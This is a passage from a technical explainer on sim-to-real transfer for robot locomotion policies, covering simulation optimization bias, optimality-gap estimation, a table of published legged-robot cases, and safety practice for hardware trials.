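The loose policy's simulated score tends to be too high even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose two gaits each earn 0 or 2 in any given simulated world, independently and with equal probability, so both have a true average of 1. If training uses one world and picks the gait that scores higher there, the winning score is 2 three quarters of the time, so it averages 1.5. With two worlds it averages 1.375, and it approaches 1 as the number of worlds grows. With one world but ten gaits to choose from, it averages almost 2, because a wider search finds more lucky results.

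Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess the simulation optimization bias. In the notation used earlier for domain randomization, it is

b = E[max_π Ĝ_n(π)] − max_π E[G(π, c)]

where Ĝ_n(π) is policy π's average reward in n randomly drawn worlds. The first term is the expected score of the policy that looks best in the sample, and the second is the best true average. The bias is never negative, because in any sample the apparent winner scores at least as high as the policy that is truly best.

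The optimality gap is the difference between the best possible average reward and the average reward of a particular policy. It resembles skill loss, but it compares the policy with the best possible one instead of the loose one. To estimate the gap, Muratore and colleagues make copies of the candidate policy and train each copy, called a challenger, in newly drawn worlds. They then compare the candidate with each challenger in that challenger's training worlds, using the same starting states and sensor noise for both. If the challengers do much better, the researchers restart training with more worlds.

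The estimate depends on what the challengers learn to do. Some of them did worse than the candidate, which an optimal policy should never do. In those cases the method searched for a better challenger and, if it found none, set the gap to zero. A jump that no challenger learns would be missing from the estimate, just as Robot C's skill was missing before fine-tuning.

The researchers tested their method on a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulated world solved both tasks in simulation. On hardware, they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole, while policies trained with domain randomization usually worked. In simulation, EPOpt, the method that trains on the worst worlds, performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under difficult ones such as low friction.

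The simulation optimization bias covers only part of the exploit premium, because its definition assumes that the simulator could have sampled the real robot's world. If every simulated motor can produce the same impossible torque at high speed, sampling more worlds reduces the bias but doesn't remove the exploit.

### Published cases and the tests they lack

Most published comparisons include only part of the procedure. The table uses the speeds and success rates reported earlier and treats accurate motor limits as the strict setting for Hound and BlackPanther2.

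| Case | Exploit premium | Skill loss | Main missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hound, with and without a motor envelope | 2.0 m/s | −2.0 m/s | Fine-tuning the loose policy under accurate limits |
| BlackPanther2, flat cap and refined envelope | Unknown | −1.4 m/s in MuJoCo | The flat-cap policy on hardware |
| Noetix humanoid, relaxed torque limits | Unknown | Unknown | The faster policy in a reference environment |
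| OmniXtreme, acrobatics | Not measured as a number | Unknown | A policy trained under strict settings from the start |
| Apollo, idealized simulator | Unknown | Unknown | A policy trained directly in the accurate simulator |
| IndustReal, overlap check | Unknown | Unknown | The policy trained without the check on a real arm |
| Midas and Bullet, peg insertion | Unknown | Unknown | Both policies in the same reference environment |
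| Laikago, with and without randomization | About 0 | 0.2 m/s | Top speed with each parameter randomized alone |

Hound has the clearest exploit premium, but neither Hound nor BlackPanther2 had a policy with motor limits deliberately set far below the real ones. These experiments therefore support using accurate limits, but they don't measure what a robot loses under conservative ones.

Tao and colleagues trained BlackPanther2's policies with the same rewards, command range and training budget, so the comparison is unusually well controlled. They don't report the flat-cap policy's top speed in its own simulator, so its exploit premium can't be calculated.

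Laikago is the clearest case of skill loss. The policy trained without randomization was as fast on the robot as in simulation, so its extra speed over the randomized policy was not an exploit. Xie and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which randomized parameters slowed the robot.

OmniXtreme's acrobatics and Spot's flight-phase gaits resemble Robot C's jump. Both failed on hardware at first and worked after training under more accurate physics, so an engineer who treated the first failure as final would have abandoned a legitimate skill.

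### Testing on hardware

The procedure requires a reference score from the policy most likely to damage the robot. Muratore and colleagues warn that behavior based on modeling errors can damage real hardware. Two G1 robots broke while researchers were recording jumps and kicks for ASAP.

An engineer can reduce the risk by first running the policy in a second simulator and checking the logs against the measured limits. If the push-off needs more torque than the motors can produce, the engineer should fine-tune the policy before running it on the robot. The engineer should then record the policy's hardware score as missing, because a zero would make the strict settings look better than they are.

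Difficulty should rise in small steps, as it did on Hound's treadmill, and the engineer should set the rules for stopping before the first trial. Motor temperature, battery current and hard landings need limits. Braking sends current back to the battery, so Shin and colleagues left room for it by charging Hound's motor battery to 81 volts instead of its maximum of 84. If a safety system stops a trial, the engineer should record which one, since a power cutoff during landing calls for a different fix than a jump that falls short.

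A tether can prevent a serious fall, but it can also improve the score by holding the robot up or keeping it straight. Tao and colleagues used side tethers on the treadmill to limit BlackPanther2's drift as it accelerated, and an overhead tether to catch it if it fell. They report that the tethers provided no propulsion or weight support and weren't engaged at top speed. The engineer should test the loose and strict policies with the same tether, and measure its tension or at least confirm on video that it stays slack.

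A short series of successes doesn't establish that a motion is safe. Hound completed all nine of its 100-meter outdoor runs without falling, but if the runs were independent, a true failure rate of 28 percent would still produce nine successes in a row about 5 percent of the time. In jumps over a real gap, a failure rate that high could break the robot every few attempts, which is another reason to start on flat ground.
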